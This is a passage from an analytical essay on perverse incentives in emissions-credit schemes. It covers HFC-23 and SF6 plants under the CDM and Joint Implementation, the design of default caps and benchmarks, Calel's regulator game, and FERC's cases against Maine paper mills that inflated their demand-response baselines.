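Campaigners described the same pattern in more detail, probably from much the same data. In a request to revise the method, Carbon Market Watch (2010) reported that plants ran below the capped waste rate when they could not earn credits and above it when they could. EIA (2010), another campaign group, said that several plants produced exactly the eligible amount of HCFC-22 each year under crediting, after lower or more variable output in the years before. If so, the caps limited the excess but also gave plants a target, and the waste cap was looser than some plants needed.

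Other explanations are possible. Waste rates vary with the state of the equipment and how hard a plant is running, and a plant might use up its yearly quota of credits in its busiest months. Schneider concluded only that the claimed reductions "may partly not be real". But ordinary wear would not usually follow the crediting calendar, and the profit from a higher waste rate was large.

Carbon Pulse also reports on researchers who judged the scheme as a whole less harshly. The CDM had issued over 540 million credits to 19 HFC-23 projects, around a third of all its credits. The researchers found that some plants had received far too many because they had raised production in 2001–2004, the years used to set their baselines, while others had received too few. The two errors may have cancelled out. That matters a great deal for the climate, but it doesn't weaken the evidence about incentives,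 since a scheme can issue the right number of credits overall while some plants inflate their defaults.

Extra output in the baseline years looks like preparation, but demand for refrigerants could also explain it. The Board was still reviewing its method in September 2004, so plants may not have known which years would count until most of those years were over.

### The Russian plants

Better evidence comes from Russia, where the rules changed while the plants were running. The Russian projects came under Joint Implementation, the Kyoto Protocol's other credit scheme, which covered projects in countries with their own emissions targets. Two chemical sites each had one plant making HCFC-22 and another making sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), a gas used in electrical equipment and counted as 23,900 times its weight in carbon dioxide. Three projects covered the four plants.

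At first, two of the projects followed the CDM's method, including its safeguards against inflated waste. In June 2011, when credits still sold for more than €10, they switched to a new calculation without the safeguards and applied it retroactively from January 2010. The third project, approved in 2011–2012, never had safeguards.

Kollmuss and colleagues report that two of them compared the plants' monitoring data with historical and projected waste levels. Starting in the second quarter of 2011, waste of both gases jumped to unprecedented levels in the two projects that dropped their safeguards. Across all four plants, the increase came just when producing more waste began to earn more credits, and it lasted. Most of the increase came from higher waste rates rather than higher output, so a boom in refrigerants can't explain it. A fault or a change in measurement could explain the higher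 rates only if it affected two gases at two sites on the dates when crediting made extra waste profitable.

The study puts the excess at 28–33 million credits, which is 66–79% of all those issued for the periods without safeguards.

This is strong evidence that the plants responded to the incentive, though it doesn't establish what anyone intended. In The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like ‘printing money’*, Kollmuss says the researchers can't prove fraud and can only point to the facts. The same article quotes Michael Yulkin, a Russian specialist at the Environmental Investment Centre, who rejected the findings.

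The projects' records are also suspicious. According to the original project documents, both sites had destroyed some of their HFC-23 before the projects began. In 2011 both projects said this was wrong and that they had destroyed none. One auditing firm had confirmed the first version, and another confirmed the second. A plant that has never destroyed its waste has a worse default than one that has, so changing the record can earn credits even if nothing changes at the plant.

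Russia's national emissions figures also conflict with the projects' claims. They put SF6 emissions at 28–53 tonnes a year between 2000 and 2007, but the projects claimed to prevent 93–199 tonnes a year between 2008 and 2012. At least one set of figures must be wrong, and it could be the national one.

Joint Implementation had a safeguard that the CDM lacked. For every credit it issued, the host country had to cancel one of its own emission allowances, so a government that approved false credits would have to cut emissions elsewhere unless it had allowances to spare. About 95% of the scheme's credits came from countries with large surpluses of allowances, where the safeguard gave governments little reason to be careful.

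### Caps, benchmarks and a ban

Both CDM caps fixed the default at a figure from the plant's own past. This works only if the plant didn't inflate that figure, and some figures are easier to inflate than others. Suppose a plant makes 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year for four years and 20,000 in the fifth. A cap at the highest year is 20,000 tonnes, while a cap at the average is 12,000, so the inflated year raises the cap five times as much under the first rule. A proposed revision switched from the maximum to the average, which Carbon Market Watch welcomed in *HFC-23 saga continues* as an important improvement.

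Capping claims at a plant's lowest past waste rate avoids that problem but penalises past good conduct. A plant that once managed 1.5% for a year could never claim more than 1.5%, while one that had never tried to improve could claim 3%. Custom penalised Batman's gifts to his caddy in the same way.

The Board suspended its HFC-23 method in 2010. According to CDM Watch (2011), the revised version would have let the Board choose either 1% or 1.4% to replace the 3% limit. In *Approaches for AM0001*, the CDM Methodologies Panel later considered a hybrid in which plants could use 1%, or a higher rate such as 1.2% if they also burned the waste from production lines outside the scheme.

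A waste benchmark of 1% doesn't depend on what any one plant has done. Since plants typically generate at least 1.5%, they gain nothing by letting the rate rise further. Each tonne of HCFC-22 earns 117 credits instead of 351. At the Oeko-Institut's prices, that is about $1.13 per kilogram of HCFC-22, probably too little to make it worth producing for the credits alone. At the 2008 peak price, it would have been about €2.70. A low waste benchmark therefore still needs a limit on output, and Carbon Market Watch argued for combining the two.

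Under the benchmark, some real reductions also earn no credit. A plant with a 3% waste rate that burns all its waste gas gets credit for only a third of it. Burning is so cheap that this partial credit can still cover the plant's costs. If destruction costs €1 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, the plant breaks even once credits sell for €3.

Projects at nitric acid plants, which also emit a strong greenhouse gas, nitrous oxide, used both kinds of default. Most western European countries in Joint Implementation used benchmarks from EU rules, usually 1.85–2.50 kg of nitrous oxide per tonne of acid. Eastern European countries mostly used their plants' past emissions, which reached 13.47 kg per tonne on one Romanian production line. Kollmuss and colleagues think the western benchmarks probably gave plants too few credits, but that these projects still achieved real reductions overall. In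 2013 the CDM's Board withdrew two methods for nitric acid plants because it feared the methods discouraged plants from making improvements that would have paid for themselves.

The European Union banned HFC-23 credits from its emissions trading system. A ban removes the reason for plants to inflate the default, but it also removes their reason to burn the gas, unless a government requires them to or pays them in some other way. Schneider had suggested paying for destruction directly through a multilateral fund. If the fund covered only the cost of burning the gas, plants would not profit from producing more of it.

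### A regulator that can't refuse

Calel (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, a comment on Schneider's article, uses a two-stage game to argue that a more accurate default would not be enough. Some invented numbers can illustrate the game. A developer can build a factory that will emit 100 tonnes, or 10 with abatement equipment, or it can invest instead in something that emits 5. The factory is the better investment only if it earns credits.

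Suppose the developer builds it. The Board can issue credits and get emissions of 10, or refuse and get 100, because the developer won't pay for the equipment without them. So the Board issues the credits, even if it knows that emissions would have been 5 without the scheme. The developer foresees this and builds. Emissions double from 5 to 10, and the developer collects credits for a reduction of 90.

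Unlike the threatener in Nash's bargaining model, the developer needs no binding commitment, since venting the gas costs it almost nothing.

Calel thinks repeating the game wouldn't help, because each developer does best by always building. That seems too strong, because a developer who had watched the Board refuse every earlier applicant would have good reason to expect a refusal and invest elsewhere. The Board did suspend its HFC-23 method, and the EU's ban shows that buyers can refuse too. The game also fits HFC-23 imperfectly, because a factory with no output between 2000 and 2004 would have had a production cap of zero.

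But refusing credits is hard, as Calel argues, because a regulator who refuses has to let a plant release a very potent gas that it could have destroyed for less than €1 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent. He concludes that the Board needs a credible way to commit itself to withholding credits and that, without one, direct funding may be better.

### Paper mills paid for electricity they didn't save

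Electricity markets provide a smaller, better documented example. In 2007 the grid operator for New England paid large customers to draw less power at busy times. It measured each new customer's normal demand over five business days and paid for the difference between that baseline and actual use. Afterwards it updated the baseline daily, but left out any day on which it had accepted the customer's offer to cut demand. This was sensible, because real cuts would otherwise soon have lowered the customer's baseline. But a customer whose offers were accepted every day could keep its first baseline indefinitely.

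The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates US wholesale electricity markets, concluded that two paper mills in Maine had exploited this. FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) describes how Lincoln Paper and Tissue did it. The mill used about 20 megawatts and generated some of that itself. On each of the five measuring days, it turned its generator down by 3 megawatts shortly before 7 a.m. and turned it back up after measurement ended at 6 p.m. During those hours, the power it drew from the grid rose from about 16 megawatts to 19. The replacement power cost around $10,000.

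Lincoln then ran its generator as usual and offered a "reduction" on almost every working day, nearly always at the minimum price of $50 per megawatt-hour. The grid operator paid $5,015 for the first day. By February 2008 Lincoln had received $379,016, and an intermediary had kept a further 15% of the payments.

The Rumford Paper Company did the same on a larger scale, according to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013). It cut its own generation by 30–40 megawatts while the operator measured its baseline, spent $120,000 on replacement power, and later received $2,836,419. The plan came from Richard Silkman, managing member of the consultancy Competitive Energy Services. Rumford's senior managers repeatedly asked whether the plan was legitimate, and Silkman and his firm assured them it was.

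An HFC-23 plant at least destroyed the gas it claimed credits for, whereas, according to FERC, the mills did nothing after the measuring week that they wouldn't have done anyway.

FERC treated the inflated baseline and the later offers as parts of one fraudulent scheme, much as Robinson would assess the arsonist's conduct starting from before he set the forest fire. FERC's rule against market manipulation also required proof that the company had acted knowingly. The penalties were nominally large.

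| | Penalty and repayment first set | Final settlement |
|---|---|---|
| **Rumford** | $10,000,000 and $2,836,419 (2013) | $3,036,419 in total, because of bankruptcy |
| **Lincoln** | $5,000,000 and $379,016 (2013) | The same sums, but only as claims in bankruptcy (2016) |
| **Competitive Energy Services** | $7,500,000 and $166,841 (2013) | $708,159 and $166,841 (2020) |
| **Richard Silkman** | $1,250,000 (2013) | $600,000 (2020) |

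The 2013 figures for the consultancy and Silkman come from Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Issues Three Civil Penalties Regarding Manipulation of ISO-NE's Demand Response Program* (2013), and the 2020 figures come from FERC's *All Civil Penalty Actions 2020* (2020). The two will pay their combined $1,475,000 over seven years, according to the Energy Bar Association's *Compliance and Enforcement Committee Report* (2021). Rumford's settlement cost it only $200,000 more than it had received from the programme.

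Rumford and Lincoln accepted the facts in their settlements but neither admitted nor denied fraud. Lincoln had earlier denied setting out to create a misleading baseline. Competitive Energy Services and Silkman neither admitted nor denied the violations.

The grid operator had changed its rules long before these cases ended. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016) records that the operator tied the minimum offer price to fuel costs in February 2008, which raised it from $50 to $121 per megawatt-hour. The operator would accept fewer offers at the higher price, so more ordinary days would count towards each customer's baseline and gradually bring any inflated baseline down. The operator accepted Lincoln's last offer on 7 February, just before the minimum went up.
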